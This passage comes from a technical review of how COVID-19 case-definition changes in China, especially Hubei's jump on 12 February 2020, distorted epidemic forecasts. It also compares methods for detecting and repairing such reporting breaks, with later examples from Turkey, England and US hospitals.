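The SIR model did no better. Its estimate of the epidemic's final size rose by half between 12 and 14 February and then fell by more than a quarter. Batista's estimate of the population at risk, made from the same counts, rose from about 550,000 to 1.43 million in two days before falling to about 500,000. The model's transmission equation did not prevent these swings, because its rates were constant and Batista fitted it to the whole cumulative count.

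### The forecast of 39,000 cases in Hubei

Li and Feng finished their forecast just before the change. They used Hubei's counts from 20 January to 11 February and described new cases on day t with a symmetric curve:

h(t) = A[1/(1 + e^(−kx)) − 1/(1 + e^(−k(x−1)))]

Here x is the time from the turning point plus half a day, and k controls how quickly cases rise and fall. The formula is the daily increase of a logistic curve, so adding up the increases for all days gives A, the final size. The fitted turning point was 6 February, and the fitted final total was 39,000. The fit's average error over the 23 days was 8.6% for new cases and 1.6% for the cumulative count.

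Hubei's official total on 28 March was 67,800, or 28,800 more than Li and Feng forecast. The backlog of 12 February accounts for 13,332 cases, or 46% of the gap. Counting all 17,410 clinical diagnoses up to 15 February raises the share to 60%. That figure may overstate the effect of the new definition, since some of these patients would have tested positive later and been counted under the old one.

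At least 40% of the gap therefore has another cause. The laboratory-confirmed cases also show this, without any assumption about the final total. They had reached 38,839 by 15 February and were rising by 955 a day, so they would have passed 39,000 the next day, less than a week after the forecast. By 20 February Hubei had about 43,000 such cases, according to the rounded figures in *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020).

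Li and Feng had themselves identified the likely reason when they warned that epidemics usually decline with a long tail and that a symmetric curve might therefore give too low a total. Their curve predicted that new cases would fall below 1,000 on 14 February and below 100 on 22 February. New laboratory-confirmed cases fell below 1,000 on 15 February, just one day later than predicted, but Hubei still had 775 new cases on 19 February.

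For the rest of mainland China, where the definition did not change on 12 February, they used a curve with a longer tail and forecast 12,600 cases, 7% below the official total of 13,600. The comparison favours the second curve, because those provinces had already reported 83% of their eventual total by 11 February. SIR-X is a closer comparison for Hubei, because it also used only counts from before the change. Without the backlog, its forecast was 4% too low.

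In a note added after the jump, Li and Feng multiplied their Hubei total by 1.4 to get 54,600. The factor matches the increase from adding 13,332 cases to the 33,366 reported by 11 February. The new total was 19% too low, although they had expected it to be too high because some clinically diagnosed patients would later test negative. Rescaling allowed for the new case definition but didn't add the late cases missing from the original forecast.

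### What made recovery quick

Chen and colleagues treat quick recovery as an advantage of their model over curve fits. The arithmetic suggests other causes: the model uses only the last three rates, it forecasts a rate of change instead of fitting the whole history of a total, and they excluded the affected days when judging its accuracy. None of these requires an equation for transmission. They did not run a curve fit with the same features, so the explanation is an untested inference.

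The same-growth rule, which has no separate rates for transmission and recovery, supports this. On the evening of 12 February, the rule would have repeated that day's 35% growth and forecast about 71,100 infected people for the next day, about 28% too many. Its forecasts for 14 February onwards would not have used the jump. The three-day filter kept the false rate for two days longer, but its daily errors were probably smaller because it averaged the false rate with ordinary ones.

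A shorter memory makes the estimates noisier on normal days, as a shorter window does in EpiEstim. The forecaster faces the same choice of memory length whether the quantity is called β or a growth rate.

The neural network of Hu and colleagues uses eight days of new cases, so the 15,000-case jump would have been among its inputs for the forecasts from 13 to 20 February. Its forecasts for 19 and 20 February show no obvious effect of the jump, but this is only weak evidence of robustness because its training data may have included the days after the jump.

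A real-time forecast gives a better idea of how a curve-fitting method coped, but a small error can be misleading. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19*, used exponential smoothing, which gives recent counts more weight than old ones. Using worldwide data up to 10 February, they forecast a cumulative count for 20 February that was 7.7% too high. The new definition made this error smaller, although they describe their accuracy as achieved in spite of the change. Without the 13,332 backlogged cases, the same forecast would have been about 30% too high.

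The next forecast used data that included the jump and was 6.2% too low after ten days, mainly because the virus had begun to spread in South Korea, Iran and Italy. The jump affected this method's accuracy only briefly, but the forecast ranges were so wide that the outcome was almost certain to fall inside them. The 90% range for 1 March extended to about 600,000 cases, while the actual count was 88,000.

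Chen and colleagues were therefore right that some curve fits, such as Batista's logistic curve, were very sensitive to the change. But Batista's SIR model was just as sensitive, so the sensitivity came from fitting one smooth history to a running total, which modellers can do with either kind of model.

### Why a rising reporting fraction looks like faster spread

Widening a case definition in stages while an epidemic is growing can distort fitted models more than an obvious jump of 13,332 cases, because the cases added at each stage look like transmission.

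Let I(t) be the number of new infections on day t and ρ(t) the reporting fraction. Ignoring delays, the number of reported cases is

C(t) = ρ(t)I(t)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the rate of change of each term gives

growth of C = growth of ρ + growth of I

If the reporting fraction is constant, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections, whether officials find 90% of infections or 1%. If the fraction rises, its growth rate adds to that of infections, and the epidemic appears to grow faster than it does.

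Suppose new infections grow at 0.10 per day, from 1,000 to 2,718 in ten days. If officials report 10% of them throughout, reports rise from 100 to 272 and also grow at 0.10 per day. If the reported share climbs from 10% to 20% over the same period, reports rise from 100 to 544, and the apparent growth rate is 0.17 per day.

A sudden widening has a similar effect on a line fitted to the logarithms of the counts. If the fraction is multiplied by F halfway through a series of T days, the fitted growth rate is too high by 1.5 × ln(F)/T. Doubling the fraction in the middle of a three-week series adds 0.05 per day to the fitted rate, so a true growth rate of 0.10 per day appears as 0.15.

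### Seven definitions in seven weeks

China issued seven editions of its guideline between 15 January and 3 March 2020. Tsang and colleagues estimated how much three of the changes raised the share of infections that officials counted. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals.

| Edition | In force from | Main change for case counts | Estimated rise in reporting fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 January | Required a link to Wuhan, pneumonia, failed antibiotic treatment and genome sequencing | – |
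| 2 | 18 January | Dropped failed antibiotics as a condition and accepted a PCR test | 7.1 times (4.8–10.9) |
| 3 | 22 January | None; changed only the severity classes | – |
| 4 | 27 January | Accepted links to other affected areas and milder illness | 2.8 times (1.9–4.2) |
| 5 | 4 February | Added clinical diagnosis in Hubei | 4.2 times (2.6–7.3) |
| 6 | 18 February | Dropped clinical diagnosis | not estimated |
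| 7 | 3 March | Accepted antibody tests | not estimated |

They worked with laboratory-confirmed cases sorted by the date of first symptoms, separately for Wuhan, the rest of Hubei and the rest of mainland China. Their model has one exponential growth rate before the lockdown of 23 January and another afterwards, with a delay for incubation. Each new case definition multiplies the reported cases by a factor shared by all three regions. Because a new definition can add people who fell ill earlier, the model lets part of the effect begin up to ten days before the change.

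Multiplying the three factors implies that the fifth edition captured about 83 times the share of infections that the first did. This fits their estimate that roughly 11,000 people in Wuhan who had fallen ill by 1 January would have met the fifth edition's definition, of whom official records contain 114, or 1%. They estimate that China would have found 232,000 cases by 20 February, instead of 55,508, if it had used the fifth edition from the start and had enough tests.

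The effect on growth before the lockdown was large:

| Region | Growth per day, adjusted | Growth per day, unadjusted | Doubling time, adjusted | Doubling time, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 0.08 | 0.15 | 8.7 days | 4.5 days |
| Rest of Hubei | 0.10 | 0.18 | 7.0 days | 3.9 days |
| Rest of mainland China | 0.10 | 0.19 | 7.0 days | 3.6 days |

To convert growth into a reproduction number, Tsang and colleagues assumed that the time between one infection and the next follows a gamma distribution, with a mean m of 7.5 days and a standard deviation s of 3.4 days. Their formula then becomes

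R₀ = (1 + rs²/m)^(m²/s²)

With the adjusted growth rates, r, of 0.08 to 0.10, this gives a reproduction number of 1.8 to 2.0. The unadjusted rates of 0.15 to 0.19 give 2.8 to 3.5. A modeller who ignored the case definitions would conclude that stopping the epidemic required preventing about 64% to 71% of infections, when 44% to 50% would have been enough. With a shorter mean interval of 4.7 days, the adjusted rates give 1.4 to 1.5 and the unadjusted rates give 1.9 to 2.2, so the bias is smaller but remains.

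Widening the case definition inflates the fitted growth rate, which also affects forecasts. The inflated rate may forecast reported cases well while officials keep widening the definition, but once they stop, the forecast rises too fast. In the rest of Hubei, extending a growth rate of 0.18 per day instead of 0.10 for two weeks would have made the forecast three times too high, even without a lockdown.

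The exact factors are less certain than the direction of the bias. Laboratories were expanding at the same time, and the estimates cannot separate the effect of wider criteria from that of more tests. The factor of 4.2 for the fifth edition does not measure the jump on 12 February, because Tsang and colleagues left out cases without laboratory confirmation. That factor also depends heavily on their assumption that infections fell at a steady rate after the lockdown. If transmission fell more gradually, the model would attribute some of the remaining infections to better detection.

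### Mechanistic estimates during the January changes

Estimates from an SIR-type model rose as the second edition of the case definition came into force. In *Data-based analysis, modelling and forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak*, Anastassopoulou, Russo and colleagues (2020) calculated the reproduction number in Hubei by comparing cumulative cases with cumulative recoveries and deaths. They obtained 4.6 with data up to 17 January and 7.1 with data up to 20 January, after the definition had widened. They do not attribute the rise to the definition, and the counts were small, but a sudden increase in the share of patients counted would raise the estimate because recoveries lag behind cases.

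They also fitted a full model with a constant infection rate to Hubei's counts up to 10 February. It forecast 180,000 cases by 29 February, with a lower bound of 45,000. A month after that date, Hubei's total was still only 67,800, including clinical diagnoses. The mechanistic forecast was too high by far more than Li and Feng's curve was too low, and the new definition made the overestimate smaller.

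Re-estimating the rates every day does not remove this bias. In the time-dependent SIR model, a constant reporting fraction scales new cases and X equally, so it cancels out of β. After the case definition widens, new cases reflect the new fraction, but most people in X were counted under the old one, so β is too high until X also reflects the new fraction.

This may explain the peak in β on 26 January, which Chen and colleagues attribute to people rushing out of Wuhan. The β for 26 January uses the new cases of 27 January, the day the fourth edition took effect. In Li and Feng's table, Hubei's new cases rose from 371 on 26 January to 1,291 on 27 January, and China's rose from 769 to 1,771. Ignoring recoveries, which were still few, gives a national β of about 0.40 on 25 January, 0.66 on 26 January and 0.33 on 27 January.

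This one-day peak looks more like the false rate of 11 February than a gradual change in contacts. The matching dates do not prove that the change in definition caused the peak, since testing capacity was also growing. But Chen and colleagues exclude the February peak as a counting artefact and use the January peak as evidence about transmission, without checking whether the definition had also changed in January.

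## How reporting breaks are detected and repaired

Once forecasters know that a jump came from a new case definition, they can discard the affected counts, move the extra cases to other dates, rescale the older counts or build the change into the model. Modellers tried all of these on the Hubei series. Each repair relies on an assumption about when the extra patients fell ill or how many infections officials had previously missed.

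| Repair | Operation | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Stop the data on 11 February | The old definition was consistent up to that day | The forecast is for a count that officials no longer publish |
| Redistribution | Move the extra cases to earlier days | Another series shows when they belong | The moved cases create a false trend |
| Rescaling | Multiply earlier counts by a constant | The old definition missed the same share every day | The share varied by place or date |
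| Break indicator | Add a term for the break to the model | The date and shape of the break are known | The term misses part of the break or absorbs a real change |
| Varying reporting fraction | Estimate a separate fraction for each period | The data can separate reporting from transmission | A change in one passes for a change in the other |

### Three repairs on the Hubei counts

A simple forecast of Hubei's cumulative case count on 19 February shows the effect of the first three repairs. It uses the data available on the morning of 13 February, once Hubei had reported its cases for 12 February. The forecast divides new cases in the last four days by those in the four days before, and assumes that the same ratio holds for each later block of four days. The daily counts come from Li and Feng. *A retrospective analysis of the dynamic transmission routes of the COVID-19* gives the cumulative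 count on 19 February as 62,457.

Truncation uses the official counts up to 11 February unchanged. Redistribution spreads the 13,332 clinically diagnosed cases over 5 to 11 February, in proportion to China's new suspected cases each day. Rescaling multiplies every count by 1.40, the factor by which those cases raise the total for 11 February. For simplicity, all three versions leave out the 1,508 laboratory-confirmed cases of 12 February.

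| Repair | New cases, 4–7 Feb | New cases, 8–11 Feb | Ratio | Forecast for 19 Feb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 11,400 | 8,400 | 0.74 | 44,100 | −29% |
| Redistribution | 18,000 | 15,200 | 0.84 | 70,300 | +13% |
| Rescaling | 16,000 | 11,800 | 0.74 | 61,700 | −1% |

Without repair, the last four days would include the jump and the ratio would be 2.03. The rule would then forecast almost 91,000 cases by 16 February, up from an official count of 56,249 the day before.

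The truncated forecast is inaccurate only for the new count. It gives 39,600 cases for 15 February, 2% more than the 38,839 that laboratories had confirmed by then. Rescaling corrects the level and keeps the same rate of decline. Its error of only 1% is partly luck, because the forecast of laboratory-confirmed cases was slightly too high and the factor of 1.40 was slightly too low, so the two errors partly cancelled. Doctors kept adding clinical diagnoses, so by 15 February the official total was 1.45 times the laboratory-confirmed one.

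Redistribution distorts the trend most. It adds 57% to the earlier block and 80% to the later one, so the decline looks slower than it was. The result depends heavily on how many days the cases are spread over. Spreading the same cases over only the last four days would give a ratio of 1.9, making a shrinking epidemic appear to nearly double every four days. Spreading them over the whole series in proportion to each day's new cases would be the same as rescaling.

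### Stopping the data or keeping the old definition

Massad, Amaku and colleagues (2020), in *Two complementary model-based methods for calculating the risk of international spreading*, ended their data on 11 February because China had changed its diagnostic criteria. They estimated an average reproduction number of 5.31 for Hubei from the early exponential growth. The cutoff could not correct for January's broader case definitions, which Tsang and colleagues found had made early growth look almost twice as fast as it was.

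Another option is to continue the old series past the break. *Predicting the cumulative number of cases for the COVID-19 epidemic in China* (2020) does this by counting only laboratory-confirmed cases, which reached 51,091 nationally on 15 February. But this works only while officials still publish figures under the old definition. Hubei stopped reporting laboratory-confirmed patients separately on 16 February, so the training data in *Analysis and prediction of the coronavirus disease epidemic in China* had to end the day before.

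### Moving the extra cases to earlier days

The best-known forecast from redistributed Hubei data is in *Forecasting the long-term trend of COVID-19 epidemic using a dynamic model* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2020), by a team at the technology company Tencent. The team used D-SEIQ, a variant of SEIR in which patients stop infecting others when they enter quarantine and the reproduction number falls exponentially over time. They assumed that the patients diagnosed clinically from 12 to 14 February had been suspected cases during the previous seven days, and spread them over those days in proportion to each day's suspected cases.

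With data up to 14 February, the model forecast 18,844 cases by 10 March for Hubei outside Wuhan, which was 6% too high. For Wuhan it forecast 54,492, 9% above the actual 49,980.

The 6% figure is weak evidence of how well the repair worked, because there was little to repair outside Wuhan. Of the 13,332 clinical diagnoses on 12 February, 12,364 were in Wuhan and only 968 in the rest of the province, according to *Epidemic analysis of COVID-19 in China by dynamical modeling* (2020). The Tencent team also report no forecast from the unrepaired counts, so the gain from redistribution is unknown. By 14 February Hubei had already reported 54,406 cases, about 80% of its eventual total, and the two forecasts together overestimated the remaining cases by about 40%.

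*An application of the ensemble Kalman filter in epidemiological modelking* fits an SIR variant that counts deaths separately and has time-varying rates to both the original and the repaired data. To repair the data, the modellers set new cases on 12 and 13 February to 1,508 each and spread the other 16,647 over 22 January to 14 February in proportion to the original daily counts.

The model fit the number of people currently infected more closely after the repair, with R² rising from 0.984 to 0.996. The estimated initial transmission rate rose from 0.385 to 0.426 per day, and the estimated initial death rate fell from 0.0073 to 0.0047 per day. The death rate fell because the repair added patients to the early weeks but did not change the death counts. A model with smooth rates will nearly always fit a smoothed series better, so the closer fit is not evidence that the new rates are more accurate.

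### Multiplying earlier counts by a constant

Hu and colleagues took their counts from WHO, which included only laboratory-confirmed cases up to 13 February and added clinical diagnoses after 14 February. To join the two parts, they multiplied Hubei's earlier counts by the ratio of all cases to laboratory-confirmed cases:

(15,384 + 36,602) / 36,602 = 1.42

The denominator in the printed formula, 366,602, has an extra digit, which would shrink the counts to a seventh of their size. The repaired series peaks nationally at 5,236 new cases in a day, compared with 3,887 in the official series.

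The neural network scales each eight-day segment by its mean, so the factor cancels in any Hubei segment that falls entirely before the break. The factor affects only segments that span the break, where it removes most of the step.

A constant factor also assumes that the old definition missed the same share of patients everywhere. On 12 February the cumulative count rose by 64% in Wuhan but by only 4.5% in Xiaogan and 2.7% in Suizhou, two other cities in Hubei, according to *The Framework for the Prediction of the Critical Turning Period* (2020). The average factor of 1.42 fits none of these cities. The factor was still growing when Hu and colleagues set it. *Basic reproduction number and predicted trends of coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* records that clinically diagnosed cases rose from 13,332 on 12 February to 16,522 two days later.

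### Adding an indicator for the break

A break indicator is a variable that equals 1 on the affected day and 0 otherwise. Its coefficient is estimated along with the others and absorbs the difference between that day's reported value and the value given by the rest of the model. In a simple curve fit to new cases, this has the same effect as deleting the day. In a fit to the cumulative count, the indicator must stay at 1 from the break onwards, because the extra cases remain in every later total.

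*Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) includes an indicator for 12 February in a regression that predicts Chinese case counts from Weibo posts. Versions in which the indicator's effect faded over two to five days fitted worse.

The regression predicts the daily change in new cases, so a one-day jump produces two large changes, a rise and then a fall. New cases in China rose by about 13,100 on 12 February and fell by about 10,100 the next day. The indicator covers only the rise, so the model's other terms have to account for the fall. An indicator of 1 on 12 February and −1 on 13 February would have matched a one-day jump.

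An indicator also works only for breaks that the modeller has noticed. Shen and colleagues left out the other changes of definition, which they judged minor because they saw no abrupt change in the counts on the release dates. Yet new cases in Hubei more than tripled on 27 January, the day the fourth edition took effect.

### When a model fits the jump too well

Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Lockdown, Patient Classification, and the Large-Scale Case Screening*, included the reporting break in the equations of a transmission model for Hubei. From 12 to 19 February, an extra term adds clinically diagnosed patients to the reported total. They adjusted 35 parameters and six starting values to fit cumulative cases, severe cases, critical cases and deaths together.

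They measured the fit with chi-square, the sum of the squared errors, each divided by the fitted value. A lower chi-square means a better fit. It was 2,440 for the reported data and 90,900 after they smoothed the jump away and refitted the model. They concluded that the model suited the reported data better than the smoothed data.

The model has a term designed to produce the jump, so it should do well on data that contain one. A better fit to the reported series therefore doesn't show that the series was the better record of the epidemic, because the model may be fitting an artefact.

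The smoothing was also a poor repair. Wang and colleagues replaced the cumulative count up to 12 February with a single exponential curve that ends at that day's total. To get from one case to 48,206 in 34 days, the curve has to grow by 37% a day. It gives about 5,200 cumulative cases on 5 February, when Hubei had already reported 19,665, and about 13,100 new cases on 12 February. The repair therefore removed cases from most of the earlier days, where it was meant to add them, and kept most of the jump.

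The close fit to the reported data does not show that the model describes transmission correctly either. The same model gives a basic reproduction number of 1.50 for 28 January to 30 April, although the outbreak ended in that period. The modelled outbreak can still end partly because the model removes about 25 million people from the susceptible group during the lockdowns. To find out whether such a model describes transmission, a modeller would have to test it on data that the change of definition did not affect.

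### Letting the reporting fraction change

A modeller can also treat the reporting fraction as unknown and estimate it separately for each period. Liang, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating effects of intervention measures on COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan*, did this with an SEIR-type model that includes quarantine and infection before symptoms:

| Period | Estimated share of infections reported | 95% interval |
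|---|---|---|
| Up to 26 January | 11% | 1–43% |
| 27 January to 11 February | 28% | 4–62% |
| From 12 February | 49% | 7–79% |

The intervals overlap so much that the data alone provide little evidence of an increase. The model also favored an increase, because its prior distributions did not allow the diagnosis rate to fall from one period to the next.

Liang and colleagues removed the counts for 27 January, 12 February and 13 February, which they thought included older cases, and filled the gaps with a smooth curve instead of using the reporting fraction to explain the jump. The January peak in Chen and colleagues' β depends on the 27 January count, and the fact that Liang and colleagues removed it is further reason to doubt that peak.

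*Control strategies against COVID-19 in China* (Lin and Peng, 2021) keeps the jump in the data and reproduces it by setting the testing rate in Hubei's cities to 1 on 13 February, so every undetected infected person enters the count that day. But many of the added patients may already have been clinically diagnosed and isolated. If so, the model would have them infecting others for too long.

Uncertainty about detection matters for policy because Lin and Peng conclude that better detection alone would explain 75% of the reduction in infections by mid-March. Their estimated testing rate rises from 0.11 in January to 0.94 in March, but for 13 to 22 February the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.95. Because there is so little information about detection in those ten days, the split between better detection and fewer contacts depends largely on the model's assumptions.

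### Telling a surge from a recount in real time

All these repairs require a forecaster to know that a break has happened. On the morning of 13 February 2020, the most useful evidence was the official breakdown, which separated clinically diagnosed cases from laboratory-confirmed ones. WHO reported only laboratory-confirmed cases that day "for consistency". It added the clinical diagnoses later, so the break falls on different dates in different data sets.

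Announcements give earlier warning but little detail. China had published the new definition about a week before the jump, but did not say when Hubei would apply it to the count or how many patients it would add. Gradual changes, such as a growing supply of test kits, may come without an announcement.

A forecaster can also check a series that the new definition should not affect. In *Supporting Real-Time COVID-19 Medical Management Decisions* (2020), the forecasters checked the number of newly traced close contacts, which did not change dramatically when cases jumped. They left their published 9 February forecast unchanged, reasoning that most of the added patients were suspected cases who would have entered the count anyway. By the end of the month, the jump had made little difference to their error in cumulative cases, but their forecast of severe cases was too low for most of February.

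But a parallel series can break at the same time. The cumulative totals imply that Hubei first reported 242 deaths for 12 February, up from 94 the day before, which would have seemed to confirm a surge. The next day, officials removed 108 deaths from the total, according to the National Health Commission. Hospital admissions could also have misled forecasters, because Wuhan began opening large temporary hospitals on 5 February and more beds allow more admissions.

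Reports from the public don't depend on a case definition. Shen and colleagues found that Weibo posts describing symptoms or diagnoses predicted official counts up to 14 days ahead. But people also post more when a disease is in the news. Shen and colleagues note that a similar effect partly explains why Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from internet searches, was consistently too high from 2011 to 2013.

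Test positivity, the share of tests that come back positive, helps distinguish a rise in infections from a rise in testing. If cases double because laboratories run twice as many tests, positivity usually stays level or falls. Positivity can mislead when testing criteria change, for example when a health service limits tests to hospital patients. Wastewater measurements avoid this problem because infected people shed virus into sewers whether or not they seek a test. However, rain can dilute the samples and the amount of virus shed per person varies, so wastewater is more useful for judging whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking than for estimating its size.

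Automatic checks flag counts that are far from those on nearby days. One simple check takes the median of the previous seven days' counts and their typical distance from it, then flags any count more than five times that distance above the median. For Hubei on 12 February, the median was 2,447 and the typical distance was 350, so the limit was about 4,200. The check flags 14,840 on 12 February and 4,823 on 13 February. It does not flag 14 or 15 February, although nearly half of the new cases on those days were clinical diagnoses. It also flags 27 and 28 January, when the epidemic was growing fast and the definition had just widened, but it does not show which of these caused the high counts.

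### Turkey, England and American hospitals

Later breaks show that the right repair depends on what officials publish. On 25 November 2020, Turkey's health ministry began including people without symptoms in its daily case count, which rose from about 7,400 to about 28,400. The ministry still reported patients with symptoms separately, so forecasters could see that illness had not quadrupled overnight and could keep forecasting the old series. Multiplying earlier counts by four would have been riskier, because the share of cases without symptoms depends on how many healthy contacts get tested.

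In December the ministry added earlier asymptomatic cases to the cumulative total, which rose by more than 800,000 in a day. Calculating new cases by subtracting one total from the next would have produced a second, much larger false surge.

On 31 January 2022, England's health agency began counting reinfections if at least 90 days had passed since the person's last positive test. This added about 588,000 cases, or 4% of the total. The agency recalculated its earlier figures under the new rule, so forecasters could replace the whole series instead of adjusting the old one. Multiplying the old counts by 1.04 would have been wrong for almost every date, because nobody could count as reinfected in the first 90 days of the epidemic and reinfections were much more common by the Omicron wave.

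US hospitals did not have to report COVID-19 and influenza admissions to the federal government from May 2024 until 1 November, just before the winter season. Some continued voluntarily, so the data were incomplete. If the share of hospitals reporting rises from 60% to 90% from one week to the next, and the reporting hospitals are similar in both weeks, total reported admissions rise by half with no change in illness. Comparing only the hospitals that reported in both weeks removes this effect, as long as they are typical of the rest.

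### Revised data in forecast hubs

A forecast hub has to decide which version of the data to give forecasters and which to score their forecasts against. The Hubei count for 12 February was first reported as 48,206, then revised to 47,163 after officials removed 1,043 cases. The next day's increase is 3,780 with the first figure and 4,823 with the second.

Hubs keep dated copies of their data so that modellers can recover the counts available when a forecast was due. The hubverse, a set of shared file formats and software that several hubs now use, lets a hub attach an "as of" date to each observation.

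When the case definition changes, dated copies of the data don't settle which count to score a forecast against. On 9 February 2020, the three curve fits of Roosa and colleagues forecast about 34,500 cases in Hubei by 14 February. That was 9% below the laboratory-confirmed count and 37% below the official one. Scoring against the laboratory-confirmed count tests the forecast they had set out to make, whereas using the official count would have penalised them mainly for not foreseeing an administrative decision to change the definition.

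<!-- Editor's note: this section's pages do not cover the breaks in Turkey, England and the United States, test positivity, wastewater or the hubverse. Those passages rest on general knowledge and need a source check. Measured effects of the later breaks on forecast accuracy, and hub rules specific to 2025–26, are left out for lack of pages. -->
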